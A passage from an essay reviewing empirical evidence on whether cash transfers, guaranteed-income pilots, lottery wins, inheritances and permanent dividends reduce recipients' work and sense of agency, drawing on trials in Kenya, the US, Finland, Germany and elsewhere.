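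Dennis Egger, Haushofer and three colleagues later designed a much larger trial to measure such effects. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households in Siaya County, Kenya, which in total equaled about 15% of the local economy. Vox's *A charity dropped a massive stimulus package on rural Kenya* (2019) reports that people in nearby villages also benefited, because recipients spent money at their businesses. The researchers saw no sign of envy this time. They estimated that each dollar transferred increased local economic activity by about $2.60, or $2.50 in later reports.

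This would have been very unlikely if many recipients had stopped working, because they would have been spending more while producing less, and prices would have risen sharply. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that consumer prices in Egger's trial rose by only 0.1%. The most likely reason prices rose so little is that the area had spare capacity. For example, a miller whose machine is idle most of the day can grind twice as much maize without buying another machine or raising his price.

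The same spare capacity makes it hard to predict the effects of a national programme. If every household in Kenya got $1,000, millers would eventually run out of idle hours, and some of the money would go into higher prices.

### What remains when the payments stop

Gains that fade after a grant ends don't show that the grant made anyone less able to earn a living. A woman who earned $40 a month before a grant, $60 during it, and $40 afterward can still earn as much as she did before the grant.

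Crosta's team found that recipients were still better off after the payments ended. For every $100 a month paid out, households in ongoing programmes consumed about $84 a month more than the comparison group. In completed programmes, the gain was about $57 for every $100 a month, with the total payment averaged over the time since the programme began. Recipients had also built up assets worth about $26 for every $100 received. The effects of lump sums and completed programmes seemed somewhat weaker after 18 months, but few studies followed people for more than four years.

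Leight and colleagues likewise found little difference between programmes that were still running and those that had finished. They inferred, but did not measure, that the effects last about 2.75 years. The average programme lasted 19 months, and researchers who returned after the end did so 13 months later on average, or 32 months in total, when the effects had not clearly faded. If the effects do last about 2.75 years, $100 in cash raises a household's total consumption by about $50. Part of the rest probably went into investments that hadn't yet paid off, or into things the surveys didn't count.

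Haushofer and Shapiro revisited their Kenyan households about three years after the transfers. Recipients owned roughly 40% more than households in distant villages that had received nothing, but there was no clear difference in other outcomes, such as consumption. Recipients looked better off than their own neighbours, but this may be partly because the neighbours had fallen behind. Researchers had lost track of more people in some groups than in others, so these comparisons are less reliable than those at nine months.

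The trial with the longest follow-up took place in Uganda. In 2008, the government gave grants to groups of young adults in the north who had applied with plans to learn a trade and buy tools. GiveDirectly puts the amount at about $375 a person. Nobody checked how the groups spent the money, but they had to write a proposal first, so the grants were not quite unconditional. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez compared groups that won a lottery for the grants with groups that lost. After four years, the winners were working 17% more hours and earning 38% more than the losers.

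After nine years, the two groups had about the same employment, earnings and consumption. The losers had caught up by starting businesses and taking casual work, and the winners hadn't gone backwards. The winners still had more assets and were more likely to practise a skilled trade.

The losers caught up, which they wouldn't have done in a poverty trap, so the grants seem to have sped up progress that most of these young people would have made anyway. This weakens the hope that a single grant can end poverty. The more relevant result for the dependency argument is that the winners didn't end up below the losers. Still, a one-off grant is a weak test of whether help makes people less able to support themselves, because they don't have years to get used to it. An adult in the Kenyan trial who gets a payment every month until 2030 may find it much harder to adjust when the payments stop.

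### When working less is the better choice

In August 2025, Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues reported that, in the area of Egger's trial, children in households that got the $1,000 grants were 48% less likely to die before their first birthday and 45% less likely to die before age five. Vox covered the result in *This cash experiment cut child deaths in half. Here's the catch* (2025).

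The benefits were largest when the money arrived around the time of birth and the family lived near a health centre. Cash can pay for the journey to a clinic, but it helps little if there is no clinic nearby. The money also let mothers work much less late in pregnancy and just after the birth. This probably helped, because much of the work in rural Siaya is heavy, such as hoeing fields and carrying water.

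A labour survey would show her as someone who took money and worked less. The income effect explains this well, since she had more money and used some of it to free up time. But she was also acting on a goal of her own. Withholding the grant to keep her working would have made her baby less likely to survive.

It is still reasonable to worry that some people will use the extra time badly. In the Kenyan basic income trial, recipients reported drinking no more alcohol than people in the comparison villages, and were less likely to say that their neighbours drank every day. Time spent resting or with children is harder to judge, and most trials don't record how people used their extra time.

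### Sense of control

In the Kenyan basic income trial, people in the twelve-year villages also reported feeling less in control of their lives than people in the comparison villages. This is the most awkward result for defenders of unconditional help. The difference was smaller in the two-year and lump-sum villages, where it could have been due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues call the result puzzling and say that the long-term basic income seems to disempower households "even as it makes them happier".

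Depression fell in all three groups, about twice as much in the twelve-year villages as in the lump-sum villages. People in each group also rated their lives about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is their best possible life. The researchers suggest that lump-sum recipients had more to worry about because they had put their money into a business and had nothing to fall back on.

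People who reported a lower sense of control may have been describing their situation accurately. If a charity you can't influence pays a large part of your income every month, more of your life does depend on someone else's decisions. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about severed links, although a flat payment leaves the reward for each extra hour of work intact. The result may also be a fluke, since the researchers measured many outcomes and a few were likely to change by chance. It doesn't show that people were making less effort, because the same people were saving more and opening shops.

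How a helper describes the money can also affect how capable people feel. In a 2020 experiment, Catherine Thomas and colleagues gave small cash payments to 565 residents of poor neighbourhoods in Nairobi and varied only the explanation. Some heard that the money was meant to reduce poverty and help them meet basic needs. Others heard that it would help them pursue their own goals, and a third group heard that it would help them support people they cared about and strengthen their community. Everyone then chose between business-skills videos and entertainment videos.

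People who heard either of the more hopeful explanations felt more capable and expected to rise further in life than those who heard the explanation about poverty. But only the explanation about community made people significantly more likely to choose the business videos, and it also reduced the stigma of taking aid. The researchers measured these outcomes immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the effects lasted. Everyone got cash, so it also can't show whether charity without a good explanation would have lowered anyone's confidence, as Ellerman claims. It does suggest that the way a gift is described can cause some of the harm he attributes to the gift itself.

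Crosta and colleagues looked for a similar effect across whole programmes. Where the programme's name or information sessions suggested that the money was for children or food, recipients had larger gains in income, consumption and well-being. School enrolment and children's growth were no better, which is odd if the labels caused the gains. Governments and charities chose the labels, so labelled programmes may also have differed in other ways.

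A trial in Liberia gave more than 2,300 households $750 each in four instalments, split equally between the two partners. Half of the couples also had a 45-minute planning session in which they chose their four main priorities. WFAE's *Needy couples got cash and a spending plan* (2026) reports that a year later, the households that had planned were better off economically than those that got only cash. Because the couples chose their own goals, the session passes Ellerman's test for help that doesn't override people's own motives.

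### Are very poor people a special case?

Very poor people may respond well to cash because they have unusually good uses for it. A tailor with a hand-cranked sewing machine can earn much more with an electric one, while someone who already owns good tools would probably take more time off. Crosta's estimates suggest that a lump sum of $100 raised monthly consumption by about $2.50, or $30 a year. That is a 30% return, which few people in rich countries could get on an investment.

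If this is right, we can learn little from the trials about how comfortable people would respond to help, and even less about people in a world where an AI had already ended poverty. Crosta's team did find almost the same effects in the richer and poorer countries in their sample, whether they ranked countries by income per person or by poverty rate. But every country in the sample was low- or middle-income, and cash programmes tend to target poor people wherever they operate, so a poor family in a middle-income country may have much the same opportunities as a poor family in Malawi.

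Larger grants provide another check, because if good opportunities run out quickly, the second $500 should do less than the first. Crosta's team compared grants of different sizes within the same study, using a ratio that equals 1 when a larger grant does as much per dollar as a smaller one. Half of their 18 ratios for consumption fell between 0.70 and 1.05, so in those comparisons larger grants did about as much per dollar or somewhat less. The rest ranged from 0.23 to 5.29, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The pooled figures show no clear drop in the effect per dollar, but the grants were too small to show what happens once a family has bought everything that would help it earn more.

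Trials in the United States are a better guide to how people respond when basic needs are less pressing, and three pandemic-era studies there had disappointing results. But the payments in the US trials were also temporary, and few working-age people in any cash trial have received enough money to stop working for good.

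## Guaranteed-income trials in rich countries

Guaranteed-income trials give a selected group a regular payment, usually for a year or more. If people who already have the basics are more likely to use extra money to take time off, unconditional help should reduce work most clearly in the trials run in rich countries.

### A thousand dollars a month

The most informative trial ran in and around Dallas and Chicago from November 2020 to October 2023. Two charities paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people chosen at random from 3,000 low-income participants, whatever they earned and however they spent it. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. OpenResearch, a non-profit, ran the study, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports how the payments affected work. The figures below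 come from its January 2026 revision.

Participants were between 21 and 40 years old. Their households had an average income of about $29,900 in 2019, so the grant added about 40%. The charities excluded people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing because they might have lost that help. Everyone got $50 a month for a while before the draw, so that people likely to drop out early would do so before they could bias the comparison. The main survey had a response rate of 97% after 18 months and 96% after 30 months. The researchers also had state wage records for nearly two-thirds of participants, and asked people to record how they spent whole days, in 15-minute blocks, on a phone app.

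| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of the larger grant |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job, from surveys | 74% | −2.3 percentage points |
| Has a job, from state records | 61% | −6.6 percentage points |
| Has a job, both sources combined | 63% | −4.1 percentage points |
| Hours of paid work a week | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Hours of paid work a week, with partner's | 40.7 | −2.5 |
| Own income a year, without the grant | about $33,500 | −$1,800 |
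| Household income a year, without the grant | about $48,200 | −$3,200 |
| Average spell out of work | 7.8 months | +0.8 months |

The state records come from employers, so they miss most freelance and gig work. If recipients had left payroll jobs to drive for Uber, the records would exaggerate the fall in employment, but the researchers found no sign of this. They prefer the combined estimate of 4.1 points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from one point to seven.

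For every extra dollar they received, recipients earned about 16 cents less and their households about 28 cents less. A household with the larger grant was still about $8,200 a year better off than one without it. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) also reports that other household members were more likely to be in education or training, which may explain part of the fall in their earnings.

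Most recipients probably didn't change their hours, even though the average fell by 1.3 hours a week. Workers in the comparison group averaged about 41 hours, so the same fall would occur if three recipients in every hundred had no job when they would otherwise have worked full-time. Vivalt and colleagues found something close to this, with most of the change coming from people being without a main job rather than giving up a second one. Low-paid jobs often offer little choice of hours, and at the start of the study, 44% of those with jobs said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

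The effect also grew over time. In state records, recipients were 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a job in the sixth quarter and 7.0 points less likely in the eleventh, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research that gave the study its highest rating. We would expect this pattern if people were slowly losing touch with the labour market.

But recipients took more steps to find work in the final year, and in some quarters near the end the difference in employment between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. After the payments stopped, the gap in the state records shrank and was no longer statistically significant, but it was still fairly large. Either the recovery was incomplete or the data were too noisy to show a full one.

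### What recipients did with the time and money

Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, according to their phone diaries. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

Recipients waited longer for jobs but did not find better ones, contrary to a common argument that guaranteed income lets people turn down bad jobs and wait for good ones. They were more likely to have applied for a job recently, but over three months they applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs than the comparison group's 5.5. The researchers asked about 35 aspects of job quality, including training, job security and whether bosses treated people fairly, and found no improvement overall. Hourly pay was 13 cents lower among recipients, a difference that could easily be chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents.

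The results for entrepreneurship are a little more encouraging. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to have an idea for a business. They weren't significantly more likely to start one, although the estimated effect grew each year and almost reached significance in the third. The businesses were small, such as a T-shirt printing business or a vending machine in a block of flats. Recipients were also slightly more likely to move to a different area for work, though job prospects there were not noticeably better.

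Education hardly changed overall. Participants in their twenties may have studied more, and they also cut back more on work, so some may have left a job to study. The researchers tested many subgroups, though, and warn against relying on this result.

In the comparison group, 31% reported a disability, and the rate among recipients was 4.2 percentage points higher. Recipients may have seen doctors more often and got diagnoses they would otherwise have missed. Alternatively, people without a job may find it easier to tell themselves that a health problem is the reason. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the last survey.

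People who got the larger grant were happier in the first year. By the second year the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and by the end of the study they rated their lives slightly lower than the comparison group did, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Vivalt's team call the effect on work moderate and conclude that other productive activities did not make up for it. They think their findings support both sides of the debate. They also argue that recipients' choices showed that time away from work is something "they prize highly", and estimate that the government lost only about four cents in tax for each dollar paid out. Other economists, asked to predict the results, were fairly accurate about work but expected wages and education to improve more than they did.

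### Two summaries of the American pilots

The OpenResearch study was one of many. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted 122 guaranteed-income pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Across the 30 that used random assignment and published results on employment, guaranteed income raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

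Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute says it takes no positions, but several of its scholars favour work requirements. In 2021, Corinth and others predicted that about 1.5 million parents would leave work if the child tax credit became an allowance with no work test.

The Economic Security Project's September 2026 memo, *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. The project campaigns for guaranteed income and funded early pilots in Jackson, Mississippi, and Stockton, California. The memo calls for an end to work requirements.

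The two summaries disagree partly because they include different studies. The Economic Security Project combined randomized trials with programmes that had weaker comparison groups or none, and with participants' own accounts. It reports, for example, that employment in a Seattle pilot rose from 37% to 66%. But people often join such programmes when they are out of work, and many would have found a job within a year anyway.

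They also measure different things. The Economic Security Project emphasises full-time work, which it says increased substantially in nearly 60% of programmes with relevant findings. Corinth and Mayhew count anyone with a paid job at the time of the last payment. In Ithaca, New York, the project reports a ten-point rise in full-time employment among participants, while Corinth and Mayhew report an effect of zero on having a job. Both can be true if part-time workers moved to full-time jobs.

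Sample size matters at least as much, and it affects Corinth and Mayhew's own average. Many trials had about 110 recipients and 130 people in the comparison group. If half of each group would normally have jobs, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points in either direction, so a true fall of four points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The 30 results range from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver.

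The average rise of 0.8 points gives a trial of 100 people the same weight as one of 3,000. Weighting the trials by number of recipients changes the average to a fall of about 0.4 points. Employment fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four trials with at least 500 recipients, which together had 55% of all recipients, and rose by an average of about 1.4 points in the other 26.

| Trial | Recipients | Change in share with a job |
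|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | −5 points |

Chelsea paid the least, for the shortest time: about $400 a month for nine months during the pandemic. The Los Angeles trial lost 55% of its original participants, so its large size doesn't make it reliable.

Dropout is a general problem. In the 26 trials for which Corinth and Mayhew could find figures, an average of 37% of participants had stopped responding. If recipients who are doing well are more willing to keep responding, the results will overstate the benefits of cash. Nearly all the small trials also relied on surveys, and in the OpenResearch study the surveys showed a much smaller fall in employment than state records did, even though almost everybody responded.

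The larger trials are more believable, and they mostly suggest a fall of about four points. Corinth and Mayhew are cautious about using any of the pilots to predict the effects of a national policy.

The Economic Security Project also says that people who cut their hours usually gave the time to their families, often by dropping a second or third job. It cites the OpenResearch study's finding that single parents were 18% less likely to work two jobs and spent more time with their children. This may well be true of single parents, but participants as a whole cut hours mostly from their main jobs and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare.

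Still, averages can hide people whom the money helped to work. Tomas Vargas, who got $500 a month in the Stockton trial, worked part-time for a delivery company. In WBUR's *The results are in on America's largest universal income experiment* (2024), he explains that he had been too scared to take a day off for an interview in case he lost that job. With his bills paid, he could start looking for a better one. In Stockton, employment rose seven percentage points more among recipients than in the comparison group, although with 131 recipients this could be chance.

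### Finland and Germany

In an experiment from January 2017 to December 2018, Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, paid 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 a tax-free €560 a month. Kela picked them at random, and they could not refuse. The other 173,000 or so people on the same basic unemployment benefit were the comparison group.

The payment was about the same size as the benefit it replaced, so recipients got no richer unless they found a job. They also no longer had to show that they were looking for work. The income effect hardly applied, while letting people keep the €560 on top of their pay should have encouraged work. For someone moving into a full-time job, the share of pay lost through tax and reduced benefits fell by 23 percentage points, according to the economists Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen.

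In the first year, the two groups worked almost exactly the same number of days. From November 2017 to October 2018, recipients worked 78 days on average, about six more than the comparison group. But in January 2018 the government tightened the rules for people on ordinary unemployment benefit, which could have affected the comparison group's results.

People who could have stopped looking for work without losing any money did not work less, and many kept using the employment services. This counts against the idea that only conditions keep claimants looking for work. It also gives little support to the view that benefit withdrawal is the main thing keeping people out of work. Recipients reported higher life satisfaction (7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8), but fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

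In Germany, the non-profit Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and a comparison group of 1,580 got no grant. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin) evaluated the results. Participants had volunteered, lived alone, were between 21 and 40, and had net incomes between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. Most were therefore working and not especially poor, but the grant was large relative to their incomes.

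The researchers reported in April 2025 that recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group. They were more likely to change jobs and to study, saved a good part of the money, and reported better mental health and more satisfaction with their lives.

With only 122 recipients, the German trial could easily have missed an effect as big as the one OpenResearch found in the United States, so the two results may not conflict. If nine in ten participants would normally have jobs, chance alone could produce a gap in employment of about five percentage points in either direction. The German results still make a large withdrawal from work unlikely, at least among single people in their twenties and thirties with steady jobs.

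### The negative income tax experiments

Governments in the United States and Canada had tested something similar half a century earlier, a negative income tax, which guarantees a minimum income and withdraws part of it as people earn more. Officials mainly wanted to learn how much less people would work, according to *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2024). The first experiment began in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 1968, and others followed in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, in Seattle and Denver, and in the Canadian province of Manitoba.

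The American experiments guaranteed families an income between half and about one and a half times the poverty line. They withdrew between 30 and 80 cents of the payment for each extra dollar earned, according to the table in *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024). The help was therefore not unconditional, and any fall in hours worked could have come from the income effect, the withdrawal or both.

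For decades, most economists thought the effects on work were small. In 1985 Philip Robins estimated that husbands worked about two weeks less a year, and wives and single mothers about three.

Even these modest figures may be too high, because the design gave recipients a reason to hide earnings. A family on a 50% withdrawal rate that reported an extra $400 in earnings would lose $200 in payments, while a family in the comparison group would lose nothing. Recipients who hid earnings would seem to be working less than they were. Vivalt and colleagues list misreported income among the experiments' flaws, along with mistakes in the random assignment and uneven dropout. The OpenResearch grant didn't change with earnings, so its recipients had much less reason to hide them.

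Recent work suggests that the old estimates were wrong in the other direction. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the economists Chris and Craig Riddell checked the original data. In New Jersey, the first analysts had discarded about half of the 1,357 families and ignored the first and last six months of a three-year trial. Canada's government had closed the Manitoba experiment without paying for any analysis, so the Riddells collected paper records from an archive in Winnipeg and increased the sample by 65%, to 821 couples.

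Riddell and Riddell, in *What did we learn from the North American income maintenance experiments*, excluded Gary and Seattle, where the supposedly random groups had differed from the start. In New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba, they found that two-parent families cut their work far more than economists had believed. They also found that couples in Manitoba became happier and did more housework and socialising. A finding that the payments broke up marriages, which had damaged political support for the policy, came entirely from Seattle.

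Riddell and Riddell (2021), in *Welfare versus Work*, found that single parents in Denver and Manitoba who were already on welfare worked more after moving to the negative income tax, which let them keep more of their earnings than welfare did. The same programme could therefore encourage a single mother who had been on welfare to work more and discourage a married man who had previously received nothing from working.

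One of the few studies of what happens decades after help stops also followed the Seattle and Denver families, most of whom had received payments for three or five years. David Price and Jae Song traced them about 40 years later using Social Security records. They reported in 2018 that adults who had received the payments earned about $1,800 less a year after the experiment ended than those who had not. Recipients were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not significantly more likely to get them. Their children were no worse off on any of the main measures.

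This is the strongest evidence from any of these trials that temporary help can reduce people's later work. But most of the gap appeared between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests that people retired earlier, perhaps because those who worked less in the 1970s missed promotions and ended up in jobs they were glad to leave. If the payments had made people less able to hold a job, the gap should have been widest just after the payments stopped.

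There are other reasons for caution. If the Seattle groups differed at the start, the payments may not explain all of the later difference between them. The experiment there also offered job training and counselling, according to Mathematica, the research firm that ran it. Because the grants shrank as earnings rose, the result is weaker evidence about help that stays the same whatever people earn.

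### Is working less a loss of agency?

In the OpenResearch trial, a small minority of recipients didn't have a job that they would otherwise have had. This could be seen as a loss of agency. They stayed out of work longer and applied for fewer jobs, with no obvious benefit from the wait, and the employment gap widened as the payments went on. If the free time had served their own goals, we might expect more of them to have finished a course or started a business, or at least to have ended the study happier than the comparison group.

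The other reading is that recipients used the money to do what they wanted. A warehouse worker who hates his job and can now afford three months off is setting a goal and acting on it, even if the goal is to sleep late and see his friends. Employers and tax authorities may prefer him at work, but that doesn't mean he has become less capable. Recipients were also more willing to take risks and more interested in running a business, which is usually not true of people who are losing initiative. They searched harder for work as the payments neared their end, so they were evidently still planning ahead.

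Most of the evidence fits an income effect. People with more money took a little more free time, as the economists Vivalt's team surveyed had expected. That alone doesn't tell us whether they gained or lost agency. A better test is how they manage when they need a job again. In the OpenResearch data, the gap in work between recipients and the control group narrowed when the money ended. Price and Song's results point the other way, but the help they studied shrank as people earned more.

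The size of the effect also matters to a helper deciding whether to offer such a grant. About 96 in every 100 recipients had the same employment status they would have had without it. Denying all 100 people the grant so that the other four stayed in work would be a large sacrifice, even if all four were worse off for leaving.

### What a trial with an end date cannot show

Almost everyone in these trials knew when the payments would stop, so they probably cut back on work less than people with a grant for life would. In the Seattle and Denver experiments, families promised five years of payments cut back more than families promised three.

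The OpenResearch participants, however, saved very little of their temporary payments. Standard theory implies that they should have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 a month more than the comparison group. If people treat a three-year grant as ordinary income, a permanent one might change their work less than the theory suggests. Trials can't settle this, and studies of permanent payments are a better guide.

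Recipients also need time to trust the payments. Vargas left his first payments in Stockton unspent because he expected a call saying the programme had been cancelled. He came to trust it after a few months, but in a trial of a year or less, recipients may still have doubts for much of the period being measured.

A trial also reaches too few people in a labour market to make employers raise wages to keep their staff, or to change the wider community's norms about work. Corinth and Mayhew think a permanent, universal payment could change those norms. They also point out that every American pilot since 2017 ran at least partly during the pandemic or soon after it, when households were getting other government payments and jobs were unusually scarce or plentiful. They add that it is even less clear whether the results would apply to an economy transformed by AI.

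The largest gap in the evidence is what happens after a programme ends. Whether financial gains last is "largely unanswered", according to a randomized evaluation of one programme 18 months after it ended, described in the UBI piloters network's September newsletter (2026). The OpenResearch team asked participants for permission to follow them in official records for 30 years, so it may eventually be able to repeat Price and Song's test with a grant that didn't shrink as people earned more.

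## Lasting windfalls: lotteries, inheritances and permanent dividends

Lottery winners, heirs and people who receive a permanent dividend can count on their money more than participants in a three-year pilot can, so they are a better test of whether people stop trying when they trust that help will last.

### Lottery winners in Massachusetts

Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery between 1984 and 1988 and obtained Social Security earnings records for the six years before and after each win. Major prizes came in yearly instalments over 20 years, much like a generous guaranteed income. The median major prize paid about $32,000 a year in 1986 dollars, more than twice what the average winner had been earning.

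For every extra dollar of yearly prize money, winners earned about 11 cents less from work. The drop took two or three years to reach its full size and lasted into the sixth. Men and women responded alike, but winners aged 55 to 65 cut their earnings by about 29 cents per dollar, probably because some retired early.

The 43 biggest winners got an average of $160,000 a year, about nine times their old pay. In the year before they won, 70% of them had some earnings, and six years afterwards only 33% did. Among players who had won only small one-off prizes, the share fell from 69% to 57%. The big winners' average earnings dropped from $17,300 to $6,800, which is less than 7 cents per dollar of prize. But the drop would have been only 11 cents per dollar if all of them had stopped work. When a gift is very big, a small drop in earnings per dollar can therefore mean a large withdrawal from work.

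Only 42% of the winners answered the survey, and those with larger prizes answered less often. Winners also bought more tickets and had less education than the comparison group. The researchers got similar results when they compared winners only with one another, which removes the differences between the two groups but not the problem of uneven response.

### Sweden and the United States

Government records avoid the problem of people not replying to surveys. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used such records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. They compared people who had the same chance of winning, such as two subscribers with equal numbers of tickets in the same draw. Most prizes were tiny, but almost 1,500 were worth more than a million kronor, or about $140,000.

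Winners' annual earnings fell almost at once by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. Someone who won a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor less a year, or 5.5% of average earnings. A prize of that size reduced the average working week by 1.3 hours and the share of winners with any earnings by two percentage points. Winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation. Those who received monthly payments lasting 10 to 50 years cut back about as much as those who received lump sums of similar value.

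The American response was larger. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, studied tax records for about 90,000 people of working age who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016. The detailed figures come from the January 2023 draft. The median prize was worth about $44,000 per adult after tax. The researchers compared winners with people who won in a later year, whose earnings had followed the same path.

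Winners earned about $3,600 less in the first full year after the win, a fall of 10%, and their earnings fell slightly further in each of the next few years. For every $100 they won, households earned $2.30 less a year over the five years after the win. If a household spreads its prize evenly over the rest of its life, it earns about 50 cents less for each dollar of prize money it uses in a year. Households spent the other 50 cents, plus 10 cents saved in tax on earnings, on consumption.

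The richest quarter of winners cut their earnings by $3.10 per $100 won, while the poorest quarter cut theirs by $1.30. But the poorest quarter were more than twice as likely to stop working altogether. Low earners have less to give up, and many low-paid jobs are hard to do for three days a week.

Winners' income from self-employment fell in both countries, so neither study suggests that they generally used their security to start businesses. In the Kenyan trials, by contrast, people who got cash opened shops. This contrast supports the suspicion that very poor people have unusually good uses for money.

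### Why the lottery estimates differ

Published estimates of how much lottery winners' earnings fall for each dollar won run from about 8 cents in Sweden to 50 cents in the United States. Part of the gap comes from differences in method. The Swedish figure is an average over a winner's whole remaining life, including retirement, when there are no earnings to cut. It also measures earnings after tax, while the American figure measures them before tax.

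The American method can be applied roughly to the Swedish results. The average Swedish winner was about 49. A winner that age who lives to 80 and earns 2.5% interest can draw about 4.4 kronor a year from a prize of 100 kronor. Winners and their spouses together earned 1.3 kronor less a year for each 100 kronor won. Dividing 1.3 by 4.4 shows that Swedish households gave up about 29 cents of earnings per dollar of yearly prize income, close to the 28 cents in the OpenResearch trial.

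The size of the prize matters too. The median prize in the main Massachusetts sample was about $750,000 in 2016 dollars before tax, compared with $68,000 in Golosov's data. Among Golosov's winners, households with prizes between $30,000 and $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 per $100 won, while those who won more than a million cut theirs by less than $1. Earnings can't fall below zero, so samples with many big winners show smaller average cuts per dollar won.

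Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American studies also overstated how much richer the winners had become and understated how much their earnings fell. When they used the same measures as those studies, they got similar results. But their results still differed from those in Sweden and the Netherlands on matching measures, and they warn against using one country's estimate to predict the effect in another. Most Swedes retire at about 65 whatever their wealth, which may explain some of the gap with Sweden.

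### Carnegie's heirs

The nineteenth-century steel magnate Andrew Carnegie wrote that a parent who leaves a son enormous wealth "generally deadens the talents and energies of the son". Yudkowsky makes nearly the same observation about children with trust funds. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen tested Carnegie's claim in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), using American tax returns from before and after people inherited. A single person who received about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who received less than $25,000. They also found weaker evidence that heirs who stayed in the labour force worked less.

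Even if people with large inheritances are four times as likely to stop work as people with small ones, most of them may still keep working. If five in every hundred people with small inheritances stopped work, twenty in every hundred with large ones would stop and eighty would carry on. Carnegie was right that inherited wealth reduces work, but his word "generally" is too strong for the sums in these data.

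The effect of an inheritance on work is also harder to measure than that of a lottery prize. An heir may have cut her hours to nurse her father long before she inherited his money. Many heirs also expect the money and may have eased off work years earlier, so comparing their work before and after they inherit can miss part of the effect. IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply* reports that unexpected inheritances can strongly affect early retirement. It also points to heirs who used the money to start businesses, and self-employed people tend to work longer hours than employees.

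Later researchers have used national registers, which cover nearly everyone. In *The Impact of Inheritances on Heirs' Labor and Capital Income* (2012), Elinder, Erixson and Ohlsson found that the more Swedish heirs inherited, the less they later earned from work, especially if they were older. Their income from savings rose at first and then faded, which suggests they gradually spent the money.

People now tend to inherit in their fifties, when their character and skills have mostly formed. If a woman retires at 58 on her mother's savings, the money has not kept her from becoming strong. These studies therefore test whether money reduces work, but they provide little evidence about how it affects a child who grows up knowing she will never need a job. The youngest lottery winners provide slightly better evidence. Swedes who won a million kronor between the ages of 21 and 34 cut their earnings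 by 5.9%, hardly more than middle-aged winners did, but a million kronor is far too little to live on for life.

### Permanent payments to whole communities

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on its oil income. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that matched its job market before the dividend began. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about a sixth.

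Jones and Marinescu suggest that some Alaskans did cut back on work, but that everyone's extra spending created enough jobs to make up for it. A lottery study can't detect this effect, because one winner's spending doesn't change the local economy. If so, the Alaskan result is weak evidence about how a given person responds. A teacher might drop to three days a week while a café hires a student to serve the extra customers, and total employment would look the same.

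Iran began a much bigger programme in December 2010, when it raised the price of fuel and bread and paid nearly every household cash instead. The payments came to a little under 30% of the median household's income. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei's *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018) followed the same households over time and found no fall in hours or in the share of people working, and some increase among women and self-employed men. But higher fuel and bread prices meant that many households were not much richer overall, and inflation soon reduced the value of the payments, which were fixed in rials. The income effect would therefore have been smaller than the size of the transfer suggests.

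The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in western North Carolina, shares casino profits equally among its members. The payments began in 1996 and averaged about $4,000 a year per adult in the early years. Researchers had already been following 1,420 local children since 1993, about a quarter of them American Indian, which let Akee, Copeland and colleagues compare families that got the money with neighbours who didn't. They reported in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010) that parents who got the money did not work noticeably less.

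The results for children were more surprising. The researchers compared younger children, whose households received the money for more of their childhood, with older ones who had left home sooner. By age 21, children from the poorest recipient households had about one more year of schooling than they would have had without the money. They were also 22% less likely to have committed a minor crime at 16 or 17. In a later paper, Akee's team found fewer emotional and behavioural problems and greater conscientiousness, the trait closest to persistence. The largest gains were among children who had started out worst off.

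The tribe also held these children's own share of the profits in something like small trust funds, which paid out at 18 if they finished high school and at 21 if they didn't. So they grew up knowing the money was coming and, on average, did better. But the high school condition gave them a reason to stay at school, which may account for part of the extra year. The casino also brought jobs to the area, though neighbours who got no payments could apply for those too.

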